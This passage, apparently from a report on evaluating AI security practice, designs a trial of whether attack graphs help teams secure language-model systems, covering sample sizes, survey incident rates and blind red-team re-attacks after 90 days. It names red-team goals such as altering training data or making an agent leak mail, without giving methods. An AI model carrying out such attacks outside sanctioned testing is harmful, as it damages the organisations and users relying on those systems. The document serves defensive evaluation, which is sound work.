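A trial with 320 findings per group would probably miss the smaller effect, so a negative result would not show that attack graphs are useless. One company could hardly supply 300 systems in total, but a large testing firm or a government agency might.

Incidents would be even harder to measure. One in five organisations in Cobalt's survey reported an incident involving a language model in the past year. A trial would need about 200 organisations in each group, followed for a year, to detect a fall in that rate from 20 to 10 per cent. According to Lagonsin, another 18 per cent of respondents were unsure whether they had had an incident, so the trial would need even more organisations.

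A practical substitute is to have a red team attack every system again after 90 days. The red team should have the same time and access for each system, and should not see the graph or know which group the system is in. It would try to cause the harms that the panel agreed on at the start, such as altering the training data or making the agent leak mail. If the graph group resolves more findings but the red team succeeds just as often, the extra fixes probably addressed the wrong weaknesses. If the red team succeeds less often even though the graph group resolved no more findings, that would suggest the group had blocked important paths.

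The trial would be more informative with a third group whose teams receive no graph, only answers to a few questions about each finding, such as whether outsiders can reach the component, what data it holds and who owns it. If this group did as well as the one with the attack graph, an organisation could get the same benefit from a short form, without the modelling.
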